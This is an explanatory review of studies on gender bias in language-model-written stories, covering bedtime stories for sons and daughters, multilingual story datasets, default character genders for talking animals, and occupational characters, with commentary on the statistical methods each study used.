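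Two models can have a similar RSA for different reasons, as GPT-4.1 (0.075) and Gemma 3 12B (0.094) do. GPT-4.1 uses about as many agency words for sons as for daughters (+0.9%) but 6.4% fewer communion words for sons. Gemma uses 10.1% more agency words for sons and about as many communion words (+0.2%). Parents therefore have some reason to worry that sons will hear less about kindness from GPT-4.1 and that daughters will hear less about initiative from Gemma.

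Gemma could be adding agency to sons' stories or leaving it out of daughters' stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues' study shows the difference between the two sets of stories but can't show which explanation is right, because it had no prompts for a "child" of unstated sex. Rooein and colleagues included such prompts, which can serve as a baseline.

The agency rate depends much more on the model than on the child's sex. In daughters' stories, it ranges from 16.88 per 1,000 words for GPT-OSS 20B to 45.55 for Gemma 3 12B, or from about 2.5 to 6.8 agency words in a 150-word story. A daughter whose parent uses Gemma 3 12B almost certainly hears more agency words than a son whose parent uses GPT-OSS 20B, even though Gemma 3 12B uses fewer for daughters than for sons.

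### Five rounds of the same experiment

The five stories from each version of the prompt amount to five rounds of the whole experiment. All 15 models had a positive RSA in every round.

The size of the difference is less stable. GPT-4.1's RSA was about 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 in the five rounds, so the ratio of agency to communion words was between 2% and 12% higher for sons. A researcher who ran only the second round might have concluded that GPT-4.1 describes daughters and sons almost alike.

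In every round, GPT-4.1 used more communion words for daughters (at least 4,245) than for sons (at most 4,080). This difference keeps the RSA positive in every round, even one in which agency words are slightly more common in daughters' stories.

### Fathers, mothers and other narrators

With all models and countries pooled, stories for sons have more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, whichever of the 12 narrators tells them. The difference in agency ranges from about 6% when an aunt tells the story to 11% when an uncle does. The difference in communion ranges from about 5% for a family doctor to 10% for a father.

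Chance could easily explain the small differences between male and female narrators, though the aunt and uncle alone might suggest that men's requests bring out the stereotype more strongly. The researchers compared four pairs of narrators: mother and father, grandmother and grandfather, older sister and older brother, and aunt and uncle. Agency words are 7.5% more common for sons than for daughters with a female narrator and 9.6% more common with a male one. Communion words are 6.1% less common for sons with a female narrator and 8.1% less common with a male one.

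Stories for sons have 11.4% fewer high-sociability words than stories for daughters when the narrator is a woman or girl, and 18.1% fewer when the narrator is a man or boy. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It is widest for fathers, at about 22%, compared with about 9% for grandmothers.

On average, agency words are most common when a father asks for a story for a son (35.5 per 1,000 words), and communion words are most common when a mother asks for a story for a daughter (50.6). The child's sex makes a difference whichever parent asks.

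### Countries, and the exceptions within them

With the models pooled, agency words are also more common for sons than for daughters, and communion words less common, for all 35 countries. Agency words are 0.4% more common for sons in families with roots in the Philippines and 16% more common in those with roots in Iran. Communion words are between 1.6% (India) and 13% (Japan) less common for sons. For every country, words about ability and assertiveness are more common for sons and words about sociability are less common. Words about morality and family have no consistent direction.

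Judging by the study's margin of error, chance alone would probably spread the 35 results from about 4% to 14% even if the true difference in agency were the same in every country. The actual spread is wider, so some of the variation between countries is probably real. This variation is in how models respond to a country's name in an English prompt, and it isn't evidence of how Iranian or Filipino families talk to their children.

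When the researchers looked at one model and one country at a time, the usual pattern was sometimes reversed. Some reversals are likely because each model wrote at most 60 stories for daughters and 60 for sons per country, a small sample for detecting an expected difference of less than half a word per story. Even if every model had the same true difference in agency for every country, roughly one combination of model and country in six would show a reversal by chance. A reversal in one model's Kenyan stories, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the model treats Kenyan daughters and sons differently from other children.

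### Models released since

Ten of the 16 models date from 2024. Muthukumarana and colleagues list the other six under 2025, but *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) dates one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of daughters' and sons' stories from a model released in the second half of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), but Muthukumarana and colleagues used it only to judge finished stories.

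In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model performed similarly to earlier ones when tested with prompts about bias. If that also holds for stories, Sonnet 5 might share the large difference found in Sonnet 4.6, but a general bias test is poor evidence about stories.

Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten models, the newest from June 2026, short phrases written like a young child's, with spelling mistakes, about things like a favorite doll or a Superman figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender, and scored the answers from 0 (always the stereotypical gender) to 1 (always the opposite). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.275 on masculine phrases and 0.065 on feminine ones, so it imagined a girl writing a masculine phrase more often than a boy writing a feminine one. That gap was no longer statistically significant when they left out phrases that stated the writer's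 gender. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.013 on masculine phrases and 0.311 on feminine ones. Claude Fable 5, the newest of the ten, scored about the same on both (0.120 and 0.115).

On this test, the models differ in which stereotype they relax, whereas all 15 models in the story experiment lean in the same direction. This test asks a model to guess a child's gender from the child's interests, while the story experiment asks it to write for a child whose gender is given. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite Lum and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and measures of bias in realistic tasks, including bedtime stories. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference between daughters' and sons' stories, yet on this test it was among the models most likely to guess a girl from a stereotypically masculine phrase.

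## The same test in eight languages

All the story experiments so far used English prompts. To get stories for a family with Japanese roots, Muthukumarana and colleagues named Japan in an English sentence, but a family in Osaka would probably ask in Japanese. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the design of *Biased Tales* to English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili.

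### From 2,916 prompts to 349,920 stories

In one of the prompts, a mother from Egypt writes that her family is working-class and Muslim, and asks for a bedtime story of 300 to 500 words for her six-year-old boy. The researchers varied five parts of this request: 27 nationalities, six religions (counting atheism), two social classes (wealthy and working-class), three parents (mother, father and "parent") and three children (girl, boy and "child"). They used every combination, which makes

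27 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 2,916 prompts.

Native speakers adapted the template to each language, and three models wrote five stories for every prompt:

2,916 × 8 languages × 3 models × 5 stories = 349,920 stories.

Each model wrote 4,860 stories for girls and 4,860 for boys in each language. *Biased Tales* had about 1,845 stories for each gender from three models combined.

Using every combination separates the effect of a story's language from that of the family's background. The Egyptian mother also asks in Japanese and Swahili, so a difference between the Arabic and Japanese stories can't come from a different mix of families. But many of the requests are unlikely in real life, such as a Thai Jewish father asking for a story in Swahili. No prompt leaves out nationality, religion and class, so the data don't include a plain request for a story for a girl.

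The models are Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. All three are small models that anyone can download, and they are much weaker than those behind the popular chatbots.

### Stories in the wrong language

A program then identified the language of each story, and the researchers dropped any story that it didn't recognize, with more than 50% confidence, as being in the language they had requested. These are the percentages that passed:

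| Language | Grammatical gender | Qwen 8B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Chinese | no | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Japanese | no | 96.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Korean | no | 93.4 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | yes | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Russian | yes | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 |
| Arabic | yes | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Swahili | no | 58.1 | 31.3 | 58.6 |

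About 323,000 stories remained. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two larger models maintain high quality across languages, but their figures for Swahili contradict this. Llama 8B failed the check on more than two thirds of its Swahili stories. The roughly 4,600 that passed are enough to calculate averages, but they may not be typical of what the model writes when a parent asks in Swahili.

The check also covers only the language. A dull or incoherent story in Russian passes as easily as a good one.

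### How another model read the stories

The 323,000 stories in eight languages were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used Qwen-3-14B, a larger model from the same family as one of the three that wrote the stories. For each story, it listed adjectives describing the protagonist (such as "brave" or "obedient"), words for the setting ("forest," "kitchen") and cultural references (a menorah, dates).

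Two graduate researchers checked the lists for 800 stories, 100 in each language, using translation software for the languages they didn't know well. They gave 2 points if the story clearly supported what the model had listed, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't. The precision, meaning the share that scored 1 or 2, was 85.625%. That is exactly 685 out of 800, which suggests they gave one score per story rather than one per adjective.

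To measure how well the two checkers agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases where the checkers agree and *p*ₑ is the share where they would agree by chance. For example, if two people agree 85% of the time when chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The checkers' actual kappa was 0.618, just inside the range conventionally called substantial agreement.

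These results make the lists usable for averages over thousands of stories, but precision only measures whether the listed adjectives are in the story, not whether the model missed any. If Qwen-3-14B tended to overlook bravery in girls, precision would stay the same. The 85.6% also pools all eight languages, so the lists could be noticeably worse in Swahili than in English. As with GPT-4o in *Biased Tales*, the model's own associations may have influenced what it listed.

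### Two measures of difference

The first measure, the log-probability ratio, gives the direction of a difference. For a category *C*, such as words about agency, it is

*S* = ln(*P*(*C* | boy) / *P*(*C* | girl)),

where *P* is how frequent the category is in the stories for that sex, as a proportion. It works like the log-rate ratio that Muthukumarana and colleagues used for word counts: positive scores lean toward boys and negative ones toward girls. The researchers cut off scores at −2 and 2, so a category more than about 7.4 times as common for one sex counts as 7.4 times.

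In this invented example, a model uses only two adjectives. It describes boys as "brave" 60% of the time and "kind" 40% of the time, and does the reverse for girls. The score for "brave" is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the score for "kind" is −0.41.

The second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gives the total distance between the adjectives for boys and those for girls. It compares each group with *M*, the average of the two:

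JSD = ½ Σ *P*_boy(*w*) ln(*P*_boy(*w*)/*M*(*w*)) + ½ Σ *P*_girl(*w*) ln(*P*_girl(*w*)/*M*(*w*)).

The sums run over all adjectives *w*. In the invented example, the average is 50% "brave" and 50% "kind." The boys' sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. The girls' sum is the same, so the divergence is also 0.020. It would be 0 if both sexes got the same adjectives in the same proportions, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they had no adjectives in common.

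If the stories described the girls as brave and the boys as kind, the divergence would still be 0.020. A high divergence therefore shows that a model describes boys and girls differently, but the difference could contradict the stereotype or be unrelated to one.

### Kindness for girls everywhere, cleverness or daring for boys

In all eight languages, both 8B models used words about communion more often in girls' stories than in boys'. This is the study's most consistent result, and it agrees with what Muthukumarana and colleagues found in English.

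The kinds of words used more for boys than for girls depended on the model. Qwen used more words about intellect for boys, such as "wise," "clever" and "thoughtful," most clearly in Arabic and Russian. Llama 8B used more words about agency for boys, such as "resourceful" and "adventurous," most clearly in Japanese and Spanish. Its typical words for girls included "loving" and "gentle."

Surveys have found that Americans now consider the sexes equally intelligent, but judging whether Qwen's pattern is outdated in Arabic or Russian would require surveys of Arabic and Russian speakers.

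The settings also differed in Qwen's stories, where "forest" and "river" were typical of boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" were typical of girls. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a contrast between activity and the outdoors on one side and domestic life on the other, although a garden is also outdoors. "Garden" was also one of the typical words for wealthy families.

The researchers picked out these typical words with a z-score, which is the difference between two groups divided by its margin of error. Suppose "forest" appeared in 40% of 4,860 boys' stories and 37% of 4,860 girls' stories (these percentages are invented). A simple version of the z-score would be about 3. If the gap were the same in all eight languages and the researchers pooled them, the score would rise to 8.6, although the gap would still be three percentage points. A high score means that a difference is reliable,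 but with this many stories even a small difference can be reliable.

The study's main omission is the size of the differences. The researchers plot the ratios and divergences without printing the values, which makes them hard to compare with the 8.5% gap in agency words in English. They also don't print the full list of words in each category. They treat "thoughtful" as a word about intellect, but it could just as well describe a considerate child.

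If the proportions are shares of all the adjectives, adding adjectives to one category lowers the shares of the others. Suppose a girl's story has ten adjectives, four of them about kindness, and a boy's story has the same ten plus two about cleverness. Kindness makes up 40% of the girl's adjectives but 33% of the boy's, even though both stories have four adjectives about kindness. This could explain some of the extra communion in girls' stories.

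### Whether English results predict the others

Ouyang and colleagues also compared every pair of languages by the cosine similarity of their scores across all the categories. A value near 1 means that the same categories lean toward boys in both languages and the same ones toward girls, while a negative value means that the patterns are largely reversed.

For Qwen, the gender patterns were very similar in most pairs of languages, so an English test would have given a fair idea of the pattern in Korean or Arabic. For Llama 8B, the English pattern had low or negative similarity with those in several other languages. Since communion words leaned toward girls in every language, the disagreement must come from other categories.

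Cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores. If Llama's differences were tiny in some language, their direction would be largely due to chance, and a negative value would mean little. The researchers report that the total difference stays within a fairly narrow range across languages, while the words that make it up change.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and Arabic, nouns are masculine or feminine, and Russian also has neuter nouns. Adjectives in all three languages change to match, so a curious boy is *curioso* in Spanish and a curious girl is *curiosa*. A model writing about a girl in these languages repeatedly produces feminine forms, and each one could make words that often accompany feminine forms in the training text more likely. English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no such system. Swahili's noun classes aren't based on sex, and the researchers left it out of this comparison.

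Some evidence suggests that grammar alone can affect a model's choice of adjectives. According to *Beyond Content* (2025), a paper on image generators, Mihaylov and Shtedritski showed in 2024 that language models tend to call a bridge beautiful in languages where the word for bridge is feminine and strong where it is masculine. Bridges have no sex, so grammar is the most likely cause.

In the children's stories, the median divergence between boys' and girls' adjectives with Llama 8B was higher in the three languages with grammatical gender than in the four without it, but with Qwen it was about the same in both groups. Grammatical gender therefore doesn't necessarily make a model describe boys and girls more differently.

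Llama's result is probably not an artifact of the measure. If the lists had kept the Spanish gender endings, *curioso* and *curiosa* would count as different adjectives, and the divergence would be large even if the model described boys and girls identically. But the same program made the lists for Qwen, where no such gap appeared.

Even for Llama, seven languages are too few to establish a link with grammar. If grammar made no difference, the three gendered languages would still have the three highest scores one time in 35, and a higher median is weaker evidence than having the three highest scores. The languages also differ in other ways, including the stories people tell in them and how much of each language was in the models' training data.

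The dataset does not include Hindi or any other Indo-Aryan language. Hindi would be a useful addition because it also marks gender. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) cites earlier research which found that gender bias in Hindi interacted with grammatical gender, occupation and social hierarchy, and that measures designed for English could not be applied directly to Hindi.

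### Why the smallest model looks fair

Llama 1B had log-probability ratios near zero in every category, so it would rank as the fairest of the three by this measure alone.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the score to limited ability. The model used a much smaller vocabulary than the other two and relied on stock phrases such as "family values." If every hero is kind and brave, boys and girls get the same share of each category, and the log ratio is ln 1 = 0. In that case, the model treats the sexes alike only because it describes nearly everyone alike. A better writer with the same training might treat them differently, and Llama 8B, from the same company, did.

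This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Llama 1B still associated working-class families with labor and Chinese families with industriousness, so it could respond to at least some details in the prompt. The child's sex may have had less effect on its stories because it is one word near the end of a prompt full of other details. Checking how often stories for girls had a girl as the hero would help test this.

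The 1B model also had a relatively high divergence in Swahili and Russian, even though its ratios there were near zero. This can happen because the ratio compares whole categories while the divergence compares single words. If a model called every boy "brave" and every girl "bold," agency would be equally common for both, but the divergence would be at its maximum. A model that writes poorly in a language could produce such differences at random. The researchers link the high divergence to low rates of valid stories, which fits Swahili (58.6%) but not Russian (96.5%).

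### Other studies outside English

The associations that newer and larger models make also vary with the language of the prompt, at least in stories for adults. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages, including Hindi and Arabic. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and the researchers examined which other characteristics the models added. The associations that human raters judged harmful were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region.

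StereoTales would miss differences of the size found in bedtime stories, because it counts an association only if it is at least twice as frequent as expected. The 18.9% gap in assertive words between sons' and daughters' stories would not qualify. The link between women and administrative jobs qualified, but only in three of the 23 models. All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, so they may have misjudged what is harmful in other countries.

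Studies of children's stories in Spanish have been much smaller. Azevedo, Ferreira-Boo and Neira Rodríguez (2024), in *Narrativas no sexistas para la infancia e inteligencia artificial*, gave the same prompt to two storytelling apps and four language models. They read the stories closely for characters and values, and concluded that AI can be a powerful tool for producing non-sexist stories. *Ciencia y literatura infantil* (2025) was less favorable about six adventure stories from two apps, in which the characters did scientific work with insects. The stories contained some stereotypes and scientific misconceptions, and the apps did not consistently treat the sexes equally.

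The two conclusions are compatible, since a model that can write a non-sexist story may still often write sexist ones. Neither study can establish how often that happens, because both used too few stories and no matched prompts for a son and a daughter. The study by Azevedo and colleagues may not be a test of Spanish, because they also accepted apps that wrote the story in another language and then translated it.

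## Stories in which the model chooses the character's gender

In the experiments so far, the prompt gave the child's gender and researchers compared the resulting stories. Researchers can also leave gender out of the prompt and record which one the model picks. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a model might describe boys and girls in the same words but make nine out of ten heroes male. Matched prompts for a son and a daughter might then show no difference, but a family that asked for a bedtime story without specifying a gender would rarely get one about a girl.

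A masculine default is a tendency to make a character male when the prompt states no gender. Most models show this tendency in very simple stories, and they almost never make a talking animal female. In stories about people at work, however, they mostly choose women.

### Counting male and female words

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for stories of one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and three versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for nothing else. The others also named one, two or six items from a list of 25 traits, such as "caring" and "reckless," and three kinds of ending. The collection, StereoBias-Stories, contains 148,082 stories.

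A program counted the gendered words in each story, using a list of 14,255 that includes names as well as words like "he" and "madame." The gender gap is the male share of these words minus the female share:

gap = (male words / all gendered words) − (female words / all gendered words).

A story with six male words and two female ones has a gap of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The gap is 1 if all the gendered words are male, −1 if they are all female, and 0 if they are evenly split. Since the two shares add up to 1, the male share is (1 + gap)/2.

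GPT-4o's average gap is 0.432 when the prompt names no trait, so the male share is 1.432/2, or about 72%. These are the male shares for all five models, calculated from their gaps:

| Model | No trait | One trait | Two traits | Six traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 47.2% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| R1-32B | 71.3% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 58.7% |
| R1-70B | 69.3% | 57.5% | 54.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
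| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.3% |

When the prompt includes no trait, four of the five models use clearly more male words than female ones. Human readers gave the exception, R1-7B, the lowest quality ratings, so its nearly even split may be due more to weak writing than to fairness.

The male share doesn't show how often the hero is a boy. An average of 72% could mean that 72 stories in 100 have only male characters and the rest only female ones, or that every story has a mixture. A story about a girl with a father and two brothers could contain more male words than female ones.

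Masoudian and colleagues conclude that naming a trait reduces the bias toward male characters, whichever sex people associate with the trait. For GPT-4o, the share of male characters falls from 72% to 64% when the prompt names one trait. But only the prompts with traits say that the story "should be about humans." Without that instruction, a model may write about a bear or a rabbit, and models often call animals "he." The fall could come from the trait, the switch to human characters, or both. Adding the same instruction to the prompts without traits would have isolated the trait's effect.

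### Caring stories and reckless stories

Masoudian and colleagues used earlier psychological research to label 12 of the 28 items as stereotypically female and 12 as stereotypically male, leaving four unlabeled. The female items include caring, gossiping and sensitivity, and the male ones include leadership, logic and recklessness. Some labels are questionable. "Resilient" counts as female because of a study of women's intentions to start businesses. Happy endings count as female and bad endings as male, on the theory that people associate women with more positive qualities.

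A trait labeled female lowers GPT-4o's gap by 0.206 on average, and one labeled male raises it by 0.097. The male shares are then

- female trait: (1 + 0.432 − 0.206)/2 = 61%
- no trait: (1 + 0.432)/2 = 72%
- male trait: (1 + 0.432 + 0.097)/2 = 76%.

The comparison between 61% and 76% is the most useful because both sets of prompts specify human characters. It shows that GPT-4o's choice of characters follows the stereotype. It also shows a strong masculine default, since male words are in the majority even when the prompt specifies a trait people associate with women.

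The researchers report that the rise from 72% to 76% is not statistically significant (p = 0.217). That is odd, because GPT-4o wrote about 1,500 stories with one male trait, and chance would almost never produce a rise that large across so many. They may have tested the averages for the twelve traits instead of the individual stories.

Some of the published averages also contradict each other. The male share for R1-7B works out to 48.6% with a female trait and 50.3% with a male one, so its overall share with one trait can't be 58.8%, even if the stories for the four unlabeled items contained no female words. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

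Two traits labeled female lowered the share of male characters more than one did, and two labeled male raised it more than one did. The effects of one female and one male trait together largely canceled out.

It also mattered whether the traits were good or bad. When the prompt named traits of the same kind, the average changes in the male share, compared with no trait, were:

| Kind of trait | Female traits | Male traits |
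|---|---|---|
| Negative (gossiping; tyrannical) | −16 points | +12.5 points |
| Neutral (sensitivity; logic) | −22.5 points | +5 points |
| Positive (caring; leadership) | not stated | −5 points |

The models chose male characters less often when the male traits were positive. Masoudian and colleagues connect this to the "women are wonderful" effect, the finding in psychology that people tend to judge women more favorably than men. The instruction to write about humans could explain why the last figure is below zero, but not why the figures for male traits fall from +12.5 to −5 as the traits become more positive, because all of those prompts contained that instruction. The models seem more likely to choose a man when the traits are unpleasant.

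Like the word counts in earlier experiments, the gender gap doesn't show which character has the trait. The boy in a story about aggression could be the bully or the victim. Some stories don't contain the trait at all. In one of R1-70B's stories for "neglectful," a girl called Lily carefully picks flowers and gives them to a friend, but the program would still count it as a female story about neglect. When 58 people rated whether they agreed that the trait appeared in a sample of stories, the averages ranged from 3.0 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral.

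### How often the models match psychologists' labels

The researchers also checked how often stories matched the labels. A story for a male trait matches if its gap is above the model's usual gap, and a story for a female trait matches if its gap is below. Half of the labels are male and half are female, so about half of the stories would match if the trait had no effect.

The gender the models chose matched the label 60.1% of the time on average. R1-7B, at 51.3%, did no better than chance. R1-32B reached 58.3%, GPT-4o mini 60.5%, R1-70B 64.5% and GPT-4o 64.7%. The majority choice matched the label for 19 of the 24 items. This proportion is higher than the average because a weak tendency is enough to produce a majority. If every story about recklessness had a 60% chance of matching, the majority would nearly always match, even though four in ten stories would not.

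Larger models matched more often in both families. The researchers report a correlation of 0.98 between size and agreement for the R1 models, but that is based on three models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. The trend may simply be because R1-7B was rated the worst at putting the requested trait into the story, since a model that leaves out the trait can't associate it with either sex.

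For some traits, GPT-4o's stories often didn't match the label. They matched 95% of the time for recklessness, but only 47% for leadership and 31% for assertiveness. This means 69% of its stories about assertiveness were less male than its usual story, which is surprising because Muthukumarana and colleagues found more words about assertiveness in sons' stories than in daughters'.

The two results are compatible, because a model may add boldness to a story when told the child is a boy and still pick a girl when a parent asks for a story about assertiveness. A request for an assertive character may resemble requests for stories about strong girls, which could be common in the training text. Nobody has tested that explanation.

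### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the University of Washington study of talking animals, had six models continue a story that began "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the ..." The study varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the place (farm, kitchen, river or store), and collected 50 stories per combination for each model at each temperature. Five models were run at three temperatures and Claude at two, for a total of 23,800 stories.

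A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, so "she" for a farmer's wife would not count. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. In the remaining 57.2%, the model either called the animal "it" (38.2%) or used no pronoun and repeated a phrase like "the bear" (19%). The model used "they" for a single animal in two stories.

The last column of this table leaves out the animals without a gender and shows how many of the others are feminine.

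| Author | "It," "they" or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

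OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, wrote few feminine animals but also few masculine ones, so the balance between them was close to that of human writers. Mistral made only nine of its 4,200 animals feminine, all of them cats.

The feminine figures may be slightly too high. When the researchers checked 50 stories that the program had labeled feminine, they agreed with 80% of the labels. If that holds for all 513 such stories, about 410 are really feminine, or 1.7% of the total.

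The kind of animal affected its gender much more than the place did. Dogs were masculine in 66.6% of stories and bears in 62.3%, while 96.3% of birds had no gender. Of 3,400 bears, 8 were feminine. Cats accounted for more than half of all the feminine animals. Feminine animals were less common in kitchen stories (1.8%) than in farm (2.4%) or river (2.8%) stories, contrary to what stereotypes about places would predict.

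### People writing about the same animals

The human figures come from an earlier survey by Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, an online magazine that tells stories with data. They gave 1,327 readers almost the same opening and told them it was part of a study of people's predictions, so that they wouldn't think about gender. People also favored male animals but made the animal feminine 13.4% of the time.

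Finkley and colleagues conclude that models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal (13.4/2.2 = 6.1). That comparison isn't quite fair, because people wrote only about the river and the 2.2% covers all four places. For the river alone, the figures are:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "It," "they" or no pronoun | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| Masculine | 31.6% | 39.8% |
| Feminine | 2.8% | 13.4% |

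The models were about 80% less likely than people to make an animal feminine and about 20% less likely to make it masculine. They more often called the animal "it" or "the bear." According to the University of Washington, people in the survey called the animal "they" in about 3% of answers, while the models almost never did.

*The Pudding*'s readers may not be typical. The magazine recruited them through email and social media and offered a chance to win merchandise. Among those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 were men and 46 were non-binary. If women write more female characters than men, a more balanced sample would have produced fewer feminine animals. Readers of a magazine that covers gender in children's books may also pay more attention to the subject than most people. The models could therefore be closer to the average parent than they appear in the table, though a gap between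 2.8% and 13.4% is unlikely to disappear completely.

### Whether "it" erases female characters

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender when the prompt leaves it open. They argue that this is unfair, despite appearing fair, because the animals that still have a gender are nearly all male. A child who hears many such stories will meet many heroes who are male or called "it" and almost none who are female. The researchers would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly.

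Few of the animals are female, but it is less clear that this is because the models leave many animals without a gender. Of the animals with a gender, 5% were feminine. If the models had given the remaining animals a gender in the same proportions, the feminine share of all animals would have risen only from 2.2% to 5%, while the masculine share would have risen from 40.6% to 95%.

A model that avoids gender less often doesn't necessarily write more female characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 avoided gender much less often than GPT-4o (33.0% against 57.0%), but the difference went entirely to masculine animals. The feminine share was lower in GPT-5.1, at 1.8% against 2.8%.

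The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from cats. People made cats feminine more often than any other animal (16.3%). In the river stories, the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, while people left 52.7%. If models use "it" mainly for animals that would otherwise be female, neutrality does remove female characters, and the calculation above understates the loss. But the models left a smaller share of dogs without a gender than people did (35.9% compared with 43.3%).

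Calling an animal "it" is also ordinary English, so the pronoun doesn't necessarily mean that developers intervened. Birds had no gender in 64.2% of people's stories. Researchers could test whether developers' intervention plays a role by giving the same prompts to a model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers users and often includes attempts to reduce bias.

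People and models were both limited to three sentences per answer, so the limit can't explain the difference between their answers. But it makes it hard to predict what would happen in a ten-page story, where an author would probably name the bear and avoiding pronouns would soon sound strange. Some of the animals without a gender would presumably get one, but the experiment doesn't show which gender that would be.

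### Mostly women at work

When the prompt names a job, models tend to choose women. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Women were 66% of the main characters, whereas a model that copied the stereotypes would have chosen them about half the time.

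The surplus of women came from high-status jobs. Women were the main characters in 97% of the stories about doctors, and in at least 80% of those about lawyers, dentists and astronauts. Pilots, chefs and professors were close to evenly split, while butchers, carpenters and computer programmers were mostly men. Jobs that people associate with women showed no similar change, and all but five of them had only female main characters. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but later models show the same lopsided pattern.

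For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used ten newer models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's Gemini and Gemma. For each of 106 occupations, they asked 75 times for the opening of a story and the full name of a main character with that job. A program then inferred the character's gender from the name. Its results matched human labels 98.8% of the time in a sample of 3,000 stories.

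Women made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters for most models. Taking the ten models together, women were the characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only five. For GPT-4o, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the American workforce.

The order of the jobs was still stereotyped. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared the ranking with two others, one based on how people rate the jobs and one on who actually does them. They used Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of occupations:

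τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If a model makes 70% of lawyers and 95% of nurses female, its share of female lawyers is higher than in the workforce, but it still makes nurses female more often than lawyers, which matches the workforce order. A tau of 1 means that all pairs of jobs are in the same order as in the workforce, and 0 means that half are.

All ten models were closer to people's ratings than to the workforce, which the researchers present as evidence that the models follow stereotypes more than reality. But the difference is tiny for GPT-4o. Its tau is 0.567 for the ratings and 0.538 for the workforce, which means it puts about 78% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the workforce. The two benchmarks are similar because people's beliefs about jobs are partly accurate.

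Showing more women in a job than there are in reality is not necessarily a fault in a story. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented workers in 41 occupations, also found that women were often over-represented in high-status jobs, and notes that readers could see this as aspirational. That argument is harder to make for an all-female cast of nurses and secretaries, which suggests to boys that these jobs aren't for them.

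These were mostly stories for adults, but the pattern seems to extend to children's stories. Spillner also asked for children's stories and saw a similar bias, though she didn't analyze them in detail. In *The Silent Curriculum*, Priyanshu and Vijay (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for very short children's stories about a child who grows up to succeed in a particular job. Both models used mainly girls' names, especially Sophie and Lily, even though the prompt asked for a unique name. The researchers had to ask for boys to get them. They give no counts, and both models are old, but the result shows that models don't always default to male characters in children's stories.

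### The same model, opposite results

The simplest explanation for the clash would be that the researchers tested different models. GPT-4o rules that out, because it appears in all three kinds of experiment:

| What the prompt asked for | What the researchers counted | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A simple story for a small child (Masoudian and colleagues) | All gendered words | 72% male |
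| A few sentences about a talking animal (Finkley and colleagues) | The animal's pronouns | 40.2% masculine, 2.8% feminine |
| The opening of a story about someone with a given job (Chen and colleagues) | The main character's name | Under 20% male in at least half of the occupations |

A person who saw only one of these rows would get the wrong idea of how GPT-4o treats gender. What matters is the request.

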